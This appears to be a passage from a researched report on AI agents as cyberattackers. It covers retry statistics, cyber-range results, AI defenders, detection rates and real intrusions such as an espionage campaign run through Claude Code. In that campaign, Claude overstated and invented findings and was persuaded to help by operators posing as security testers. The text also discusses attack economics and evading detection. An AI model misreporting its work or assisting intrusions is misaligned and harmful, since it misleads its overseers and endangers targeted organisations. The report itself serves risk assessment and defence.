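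The table compares the share of tasks each model solved at least once with the share the formula gives if every task has the average success rate.

| Model and tasks | Source | Solved on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, contest programming | Brown and colleagues | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software bugs | Brown and colleagues | 15.9% | 250 | about 100% | 56% |
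| GPT-5, mathematics | Epoch AI | 29% | 32 | about 100% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra, games | *CUA-SWE* | 37.9% | 3 | 76% | 62.1% |

Retries helped in every case, but much less than the formula suggests, and the returns shrank. GPT-5's second run added 16 solved problems, while going from 16 runs to 32 added only four.

Retrying a cheap model can still be better value than running an expensive one once. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Those models and prices are out of date, but attackers today still have to weigh many cheap attempts against one expensive attempt.

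### Why the average grows slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the gap in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that on each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The formula fails for the average across problems because the problems differ in difficulty.

Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so that the average is 50%. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then

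1 / (k + 1),

or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every task had a 50% rate, only 0.1% would remain after ten attempts. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks and leave the hard ones, on which each further attempt achieves less. A task with a 1% success rate has a 90% chance of surviving ten attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that the average follows a power law, so once a model has solved most of the tasks, each doubling of the attempts shrinks the unsolved share by about the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough tasks have success rates close to zero, and that the number of such tasks determines how fast the unsolved share falls. If the unsolved share after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b), an even spread of success rates corresponds to b = 1, and each doubling halves the unsolved share. With more very hard tasks, b might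 be 0.3, and halving the unsolved share would take ten times as many attempts.

They also found an exception in data on attempts to get past models' safeguards. One model's safeguards failed on every request within the allowed number of attempts. Since none of the requests was very hard for that model, the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

When targets vary in difficulty, each failure is evidence that the attacker has picked a hard one. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the first attempt on an unknown target has a 50% chance of success. After ten failures the next attempt has about an 8% chance, and after 100 failures about 1%. A gang that will accept any victim should move on after a few tries, but a spy who needs one particular system can't switch targets.

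### One target and 400 runs

Repeated runs against a single target remove the problem of uneven difficulty. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each attack an isolated machine with three deliberately weak services 100 times. A run could take up to 25 steps and counted as a full success if the model broke into all three services.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Most common failure |
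|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up within the first few steps (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Server errors cut the run short (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the attack finished too early (52 runs) |

All four models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the success rates matter less than the reasons for failure.

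Claude's 39 failures came from overloaded servers at Anthropic. Erdem mistook the errors for refusals in an earlier draft. Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without a server error and in three of the 42 runs with one. Its success rate with working servers was therefore probably at least 95%, and the overall 61% success rate mostly reflects how overloaded the servers were that night.

Those failures were correlated. When one call to the server failed, the next call in the same run failed about 88% of the time. Claude broke into one of the three services in 84% of its first 50 runs but only 54% of the last 50. An attacker would probably have failed again by retrying immediately but succeeded by waiting for the servers to recover.

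Retries can fix the kind of failure Qwen had. In 51 of the 52 runs it ended too early, it had already broken into one or two services. If its runs were independent, a 25% success rate would give a 94% chance of at least one full success in ten runs.

Because Erdem planted the weaknesses, success was always possible, and every failure came from the model or the test set-up. The target is therefore useful for measuring how much identical runs vary, but it can't show how often a model would get into a machine without planted weaknesses, where the success rate might be zero. The test also used only one target, with one level of difficulty and nobody defending it. The four rates can't be ranked quite fairly either, since Claude accidentally ran at a higher temperature than the others.

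### Blind spots that retries don't fix

A model may have no chance on some tasks, although repeated failures can't prove it. Epoch AI picked ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs and ran it 100 more times on each, and it failed every time. These 1,000 failures put its average success rate across the ten problems below about 0.3%.

Even so, an attacker may be able to afford the attempts needed at a success rate that low. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it. At $3.81 a run, the average on Irregular's encryption task, that many attempts would cost about $2,700.

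Blind spots seem to be common in weak models. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and the agent failed all eight runs on 83 of them. Some of these could have been bad luck, since a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of eight straight failures. But when two modified versions of the agent were run on the same 83 tasks, only 10 of 664 runs succeeded. A 10% success rate would have produced about 66 successes, so most of the tasks were far harder than that.

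A different model may solve tasks that the first one repeatedly fails. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave leading agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved repairing security flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks every time, 44 some of the time and 68 never. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 every time and 66 some of the time, so it solved more tasks at least once (79.2% compared with 72.8%). It solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

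Three of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, while the best of them solved 198 alone. Some of that gain may come from having twelve attempts at each task instead of four. But an attacker can use several models, and an evaluator who tests only one will miss the tasks that another could solve.

Different models' successes overlapped more on Epoch AI's mathematics problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model had, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. A new tool can therefore let a model solve tasks on which retries had failed.

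A new model can also solve problems that earlier models failed repeatedly. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems in the hardest tier that no model had solved in any earlier run. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro then scored about 50% on the 290 problems of the other tiers, more than GPT-5 had managed in 32 runs. A developer who finds that retries don't help its current model therefore can't conclude that the next one will fail too.

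### Attempts that learn from failure

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because an attacker doesn't have to repeat the same attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared plain repetition with retries that took account of the previous failure, using puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. The retries that learned from failure solved more puzzles in the same number of attempts. The researchers conclude that a best-of-k score based on plain repetition understates the threat.

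By one estimate, less than $36 of computing was enough to raise the agent's score by more than 40% relative to its starting point, a 58% success rate on one attempt. The model is old and the puzzles were easy, so the gain may not be the same size on harder targets.

Even modest learning between attempts can greatly increase an attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance on each of the first ten attempts, 4% on each of the next ten and 8% on each of the last ten. The chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 76%, compared with 45% if the rate stays at 2%.

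To learn from a failed attempt, an attacker needs information about what went wrong, and how much is available depends on the target. An attacker with a private copy can examine every failure. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt on a target that can't be reset, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker facing such a target may learn only that the attempt failed.

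### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it among runs. If the chance of success were the same in every hour of a run, one 12-hour run would be as likely to succeed as two 6-hour runs. A long run does better if it builds on its earlier progress, and several short runs do better if a run tends to get stuck on a bad idea.

Some agents do get stuck. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), researchers doubled an agent's time on a machine-learning task from 6 hours to 12, and its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Taking the better of two 6-hour runs would have raised it by about 3.4 points. Wei and colleagues saw agents repeat the same command over and over in longer runs. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model that kept reaching its token limit on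 hacking puzzles succeeded no more often when researchers gave it more tokens.

Very short runs are also wasteful. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), with a budget of 40 rounds of improvement, 40 separate one-round attempts reached a best score of 36.4, while the best mix of run lengths reached 45.4. *SEAR* (2026), a robotics study, recommends running several full-length sessions when there is enough computing power, instead of splitting one budget into short sessions.

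Splitting a budget among several agents sometimes makes little difference. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), four agents working in parallel reached good solutions sooner than one agent, but there was no clear difference for the same money. The study had only five runs of each setup, and the four agents shared their results, so it is weak evidence about fully separate attempts.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. The researchers ran six models five times on each task and calculated how the results would change if they divided the same total budget differently. Separate attempts helped most on questions answered without tools, and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its files and programs.

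Breaking into a network is closer to the second kind of task, because an intruder builds on access already gained. This suggests that an attacker with a limited budget would do better with a few long runs than with many short ones. The researchers left their two sets of cyber tasks out of that comparison, but they did find that models kept improving on cyber tasks when given much larger budgets for a single run.

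A best-of-k score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states how long each attempt could last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets.

### Success rates for each task

Evaluators could answer much of this question by publishing how often a model succeeded on each task. *Bank-World* (2026) reports this for 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while an Opus model solved 17 at least once and six every time. The Gemini model is therefore better only for someone who can discard failures.

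With the number of successes on each task, a reader can estimate best-of-k for any k up to the number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula for C successes in N runs, in which the brackets stand for the number of ways to choose k runs:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

If one of ten runs succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts (k = 5) is 50%, because a random five of the ten runs have an even chance of including the success. Putting the observed 10% into the usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 41%, and this formula underestimates the chance on average.

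Predicting success over more attempts than were run requires an assumption about the hardest tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a curve to the spread of success rates across tasks and uses it to predict results for more attempts. Its predictions were more accurate when difficult problems got more of the runs than when every problem got the same number.

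The rates also need a margin of error. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target, which still leaves a margin of about 18 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@k* that evaluators should replace best-of-k with an estimated success rate and a range of plausible values, because best-of-k rankings are unstable when there are few runs. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) adds that evaluators should account for related questions, since treating them as independent can make the margin of error look less than a third of its true size. Such reporting is still uncommon, and Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers give results from a single run and few state how many runs they used.

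For tasks that a model never solves in testing, the number of runs should depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. To claim with 95% confidence that an attacker with k independent attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, a developer needs about 28 runs per attempt, all of them failures. For an attacker with 50 attempts, that means about 1,400 runs per task. The 30 runs per challenge that Anthropic has used would support the claim only for an attacker with one attempt.

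## Do defenders notice failed attempts? Evidence from simulated networks

On a live network, the number of retries an attacker gets depends on d, the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and end the campaign. Researchers have studied AI attackers on networks mostly in cyber ranges, and have measured the attackers' success rates much better than their chances of being caught.

### What a cyber range leaves out

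In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) argues that these challenges are too simple for advanced models and represent defensive monitoring poorly. A cyber range instead joins many simulated machines into a network with firewalls, servers and user accounts, so an intruder who gets into one machine has to find a way to the next. Ghanem describes ranges with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

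Failed attempts are easier to notice on a simulated network than in a real company, because a simulated network has no employees. In a real company, people mistype passwords, log in from hotels and run odd programs, and a security analyst has to pick out the intruder's failures from all this activity. On a simulated network, nearly all the odd activity comes from the intruder. Real defenders also have to keep systems running for employees and customers, so they can't take the company's website offline every time someone probes it. Both differences make defence look easier on a simulated network than it is in practice.

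Many cyber ranges have no defenders, so a failed step only uses up tokens. An agent that gets in after guessing 10,000 passwords receives the same score as one that gets in on its first guess.

### Success on networks that nobody watched

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, is a range of this kind. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

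Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April but got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result didn't show how well it could attack the equipment. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

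Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%. So some of the apparent improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, although no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

On both ranges, Mythos Preview started with access to the network and faced no active defenders. AISI didn't penalise the model for actions that would set off security alerts, and said it couldn't tell from these tests whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

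AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building it took five months, and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would complete it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had completed it. The figures below come from Help Net Security and Mathur.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
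|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. When every run succeeds, an attacker with these models would not have to pay for failed attempts.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its office, management and research systems are separate, and administrators have a dedicated workstation. Endpoint protection, security software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, runs automatically. AISI's only instruction to the models was to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator account. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal, so the models had to find one themselves.

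Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company of this kind. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows protection for stored passwords that worked badly on simulated machines. The software updates dated from before September 2026. The router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models that start both outside and inside the network.

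The endpoint protection stopped none of the 23 completed runs, which is evidence that such software isn't enough by itself against these models. But on a real network, the software also raises alerts for people to investigate, and Zero Energy had no security team to respond to them.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, also warned that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own.

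The two remarks apply to different companies. For a company that has endpoint protection but nobody to read its alerts, d is close to zero, and Zero Energy is a fair imitation apart from simplifications such as its lack of users. For a company with a capable team, the test measures only the chance of success if the team never acts.

### Adding defenders to the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares how far an AI attacker got in simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks, so both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

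The researchers counted captured flags on two small networks and the machines the attacker fully controlled on two larger ones. On the small networks, they tried a single defender on one machine, a defender on every machine, and one defender controlling all the machines.

| Network | Defender | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | On one machine only | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
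| 6 machines | On or in control of every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | On one machine only | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | On or in control of every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 machines | 0 |

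Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results by saying that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the enterprise network, where the attacker took six machines instead of 11. Their summary leaves out the weaker set-ups. When only one machine had a defender, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. When alias2-mini defended the enterprise network, the attacker took as many machines as it did with no defender.

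In the run behind the 55%, the attacker gained control of the company's central account system, which is what an intruder would want. The defender slowed the attack from four hours to about 12 but didn't prevent it.

### Hardening or detection

A drop in the attacker's success doesn't give an estimate of d, because the defenders hardened the systems as well as watching for the intruder. They changed passwords, closed connections and tightened firewalls, which lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if nobody ever notices a failure.

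On the small networks, defenders succeeded mostly by hardening their machines. The defender in control of all six machines finished securing them within three minutes. On the 30-machine network, the defenders' firewall rules blocked everyone, including the attacker, from reaching any server. A company that sells through those servers couldn't accept this, but the experiment didn't penalize defenders for lost business.

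The defenders of the larger networks had a 30-minute head start. On the military network, Opus 4.6 used it to remove malware left by an earlier simulated intrusion and to tighten the firewalls. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker tried to get around the block for the remaining six hours but failed.

alias2-mini also lost no machines on that network, but it never noticed the attack. It was watching the inner part of the network while the attacker worked on the outer part. Strong passwords and limits on repeated guesses, in place before the defender arrived, kept the attacker out, so the lack of losses doesn't show that detection worked.

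Comparing 16 machines with none also overstates the difference defenders made on the military network. The attacker needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take the 16 machines, while the defended runs lasted about seven hours and under five hours. In an undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker took only three machines, so three is a fairer comparison than 16.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran most of these set-ups once, and they acknowledge that defenders vary from run to run and need statistical testing. Their runs also don't separate the effect of hardening a network from the effect of watching it and responding. To do that, a researcher could test the same attacker against a hardened network that nobody watches, an unhardened network with a defender who only watches and responds, a network with both and a network with neither.

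### When defenders notice but don't stop the attack

The enterprise runs show why noticing an attacker isn't enough. Opus 4.6 recorded 6,192 password guesses, detected the attack after about two hours and blocked the attacker's address. It had changed the company's passwords but left the factory login on the monitoring system. The attacker used that login to recover the new passwords and won about ten hours after the first detection.

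The smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker after about 20 minutes. The researchers call this ten times faster, but their approximate figures give a factor of six. The faster detection made no difference to the outcome. At hour four, the defender accidentally locked itself out of its machine.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more attacks on the enterprise and military networks. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, told to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. Each defender model faced each imitation once on each network, again with a 30-minute head start. The researchers recorded the time from the attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response.

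| Network | Runs | Defender noticed | Defender never noticed | No clear result | Runs counted as compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Military | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues write that the defenders missed three attackers completely, but their table lists four. In the 13 runs where the defender noticed the attacker, it took the defender between 8 minutes and about two hours, with a median of about 30 minutes. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, reports that intruders take 29 minutes on average to get from their first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. So by the time a defender who needs half an hour notices an average intruder, at least two machines are compromised.

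Early detection didn't predict a better result. On the enterprise network, the defender that noticed after 8 minutes lost all 12 of the machines the researchers counted, including its own. On the military network, defenders that noticed after 10 to 90 minutes lost nothing, and the one that never noticed also lost nothing. Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' layouts. The military network's separate sections kept the attacker at the edge, while an intruder on the enterprise network could move around easily once inside.

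The quality of the defence still affected how much the attacker got. On the enterprise network, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was, mostly because Opus 4.6 changed more of the factory passwords before the attack began. In one of the ten runs that the researchers counted as compromised, the attacker took over only two machines and never got past the edge of the network. That doesn't meet their definition of compromise, which requires control of the central accounts or at least three machines.

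These runs suggest that evaluators should split d into the chance that defenders notice a failure and the chance that they then end the campaign. By the researchers' count, defenders on the enterprise network noticed the attacker in 70% of runs but stopped it in none. An evaluator who used 70% as d in the campaign formula would greatly overestimate the protection. If defenders noticed 70% of failures and ended the campaign after half of those, d would be 35%.

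### How much noise the attackers made

The detection figures also depend on how stealthy the attackers were. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacking model to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and leave few traces, but it scanned the network and guessed passwords so heavily that it set off thousands of alerts. They conclude that their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect an attacker, and they leave open whether instructions alone can make a model stealthy.

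The attackers that Balassone and colleagues tested behaved similarly. Scanning and password guessing usually gave them away, and none used standard concealment methods, even when imitating groups known for stealth. But in eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing machines. Commands sent through that software looked like routine administration, which made the attacker harder to detect even though it made no special effort to hide.

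A run counts as one attempt but can contain thousands of failed actions, and the chance of detection depends on how many it contains. Suppose a defender notices one wrong password in 1,000. An agent that enters ten wrong passwords has a 1% chance of getting caught, while one that enters 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. On the military network, the attackers facing Opus 4.6 made between 5,000 and more than 50,000 guesses, so we can infer little from their detection rates about whether an agent that guessed only a few times would be caught.

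Failed attempts also aren't detected independently of one another. In one run on the military network, an attacker made more than 80,000 guesses and alias2-mini never noticed. If each guess had an independent chance of detection, the rule of three would put that chance below about one in 27,000. More likely, the defender was missing that kind of activity entirely, as it did in the earlier experiment when it watched the wrong part of the network. An attacker can keep failing undetected in such a blind spot, but may be caught within its first hundred guesses where monitoring works.

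AISI saw a difference of this kind on a real system. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute had several models attack a test copy of its research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step way to do this, using less than £150 worth of tokens.

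The test copy had the same monitoring as the platform that AISI's staff use. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. So for the same activity, d would be zero for a company with only the basic system and above zero for one with the advanced system and staff to act on its alerts.

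This evidence comes from real monitoring products, which the simulated networks only partly imitate. But it's a single case, AISI doesn't say how many of the agent's actions the advanced system caught, and nobody was trying to stop the agent when an alert came in. Still, it suggests that good monitoring tends to pick up repeated failure, as it did on the ranges.

The one direct comparison gives little sign that newer models are better at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scored models on evasion, or avoiding detection, separately from their skill at attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% on evasion and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Between the two models, the average rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws.

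Of these two models, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, while GPT-6 Astra always did. A model can evidently become much better at breaking into a network without becoming better at hiding, so success rates on unwatched ranges can't be used to measure stealth. However, Irregular's evasion tasks are short and separate, and a model could do better or worse over a 40-hour intrusion.

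In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, policy researchers Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues predict that defenders will be worse at detecting attacks by AI agents than traditional attacks. The simulated networks can't confirm or refute this, because they had no human attackers for comparison and their AI attackers were unusually loud. An agent that makes as many mistakes as a human intruder, but within minutes, could be easier to notice and still harder to stop.

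### Near-certain success without defenders

Best-of-k and all-attempts-succeed give almost the same result when a model succeeds on nearly every attempt, but they can differ widely at lower success rates. At the 30% success rate that Mythos Preview first reached on The Last Ones, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%, while the chance of all ten succeeding is about one in 170,000. At a 100% success rate, both metrics are 100%, so it doesn't matter which one is reported for that task.

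GPT-6.2 Astra may not have reached this point, since its 12 straight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. At that rate, it would have only an 8% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. AISI would need about 285 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that this chance is at least 90%. At the median cost of $168 per run, those runs would cost roughly $48,000 in tokens.

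Defenders can notice an attempt that goes on to succeed, so even a perfect success rate would leave the question of detection open. The campaign formula doesn't capture this, because d matters only when an attempt fails and drops out once p reaches 100%. Long runs give defenders time to notice, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, describes the models as forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. On a live network, each failed experiment could leave a trace for defenders to find.

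Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team that was monitoring and responding. Avoiding the team depends on stealth, which the ranges have barely measured. Outpacing it means finishing the attack before the team can stop it. In the one run where Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' defender fully contained the attacker, noticing and blocking it took 48 minutes, less than a sixth of the time GPT-6.2 Astra needed on its fastest run. A team that good would have had hours to spare on Zero Energy if the model made as much noise as Opus 4.6 did. Newer models may also be faster, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was less than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

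In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Tests on these ranges would need to record when the first alert came, whether anyone acted on it, and whether the intruder still reached the goal. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed unless a security team caught it in time. If the team caught it in 5% of runs, it would succeed in 95%, but if the team caught it in 80%, it would succeed in only 20%. It would score 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy in both cases.

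## What failures have cost attackers who use AI

Nothing happens to the people running an attack in a cyber range when it fails, but reports on real intrusions give some idea of what attackers lose by failing. AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies publish these reports after they find someone misusing their services or attacking organisations they help protect. Since late 2025, several have described attackers who left much of the work to AI agents.

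### The espionage campaign against 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Human operators chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and people approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of the targets.

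If a handful means five, the group succeeded against one target in six. At that rate, an attacker trying to get into at least one of the 30 would have had a better than 99% chance, while an attacker that needed one particular agency would have had a 17% chance. Anthropic doesn't say which targets mattered most to the operators. The rate is also per target, and the agents may have tried many ways into each one.

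Some of the failures came from Claude, which often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking may not have taken long, though. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

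Anthropic, the AI provider, noticed the campaign, and its report doesn't mention any victim who noticed it first. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, but Anthropic eventually detected their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

The group's volume of activity led to its detection, and successful intrusions added to that volume along with failed ones. The detection also threatened the work on all 30 targets at once. But the bans took away only the group's access to Claude. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had handed lasting access to other teams after some break-ins, so a ban would not have removed intruders from those networks.

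### Moving on from hard targets

An attacker who will accept any target loses much less from a failure. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, with limited technical skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this actor used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The actor tried commonly reused passwords on firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

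When the actor met strong defences, it moved on to easier targets. In its notes, it recorded repeated failures inside victims' networks because the owners had already fixed a flaw or closed a route, or because an attack didn't apply to the victim's operating system. It concluded that one victim's most important machines were "well-protected". AWS says the actor couldn't work out why an attack had failed or find another approach when the standard ones didn't work.

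This is the clearest case of failures that cost an attacker almost nothing, because it could simply move on to another target. The actor took over about 15 firewalls a day despite its lack of skill. AWS doesn't report how many devices the actor tried, so its success rate is unknown. Even at 1%, it would have needed to try only about 60,000 devices to get into 600.

The actor's worst mistake was carelessly leaving attack plans, stolen data and the code for its tools on a server that anyone could open, which let AWS study the whole campaign. AWS shared its findings with partners and says this made the actor less effective, but it doesn't report an arrest.

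### 151,000 failed logins

In October 2026, attackers failed far more often but still eventually succeeded. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attacks to Storm-0940, a group it links to the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents carry out an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. Its developer said it was meant for authorised security tests.

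From 10 to 14 October, the group's systems guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. Almost 98% of the attempts were on locked accounts, where even a correct password normally fails. Only about 3,000 attempts, or ten per account, could have tested a password. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the success rate per guess. If all 151,000 attempts had tested a password, the limit would be 0.002%.

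The locks protected those accounts, but the group then used the same range of internet addresses to try to enter the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. This time it used stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software. ConnectWise's customers had already given its backup service access to their systems, so the group needed no passwords from them. By 17 October, the security firm Huntress had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organisations, and the sign-ins had succeeded at more than 300 of them. Nobody has established how the group stole the credentials, or how many organisations it went on to compromise.

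If each failed login had carried even a one in 10,000 chance of ending the campaign, the group would have had about a one in 3.6 million chance of continuing after 151,000 of them. The failures weren't independent, but they evidently did the group very little harm.

The ConnectWise credentials were much harder to replace than a wrong password guess. When ConnectWise noticed the unauthorised access, it suspended the backup service and two others, which threatened the group's route into all of those customers at once. In some organisations the group had already added its own credentials, set to last until 2028. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), Microsoft says that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group still gained lasting, privileged access to many organisations' cloud systems. In several attacks, it gained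 privileged access in less than three hours.

The FBI warns in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may trigger alerts, but that defenders have little time to respond before the attackers reach their goal. Security software did block some attempts to move from one machine towards a network's central account servers.

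### Noisy attackers who lose little

Attackers using AI tools often make no effort to hide. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign against more than a dozen organisations in late October and November. The agents tried stolen passwords, sign-up pages, password resets and open storage, and often labelled their activity with words such as "pentest". McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google that sells protection against such attacks.

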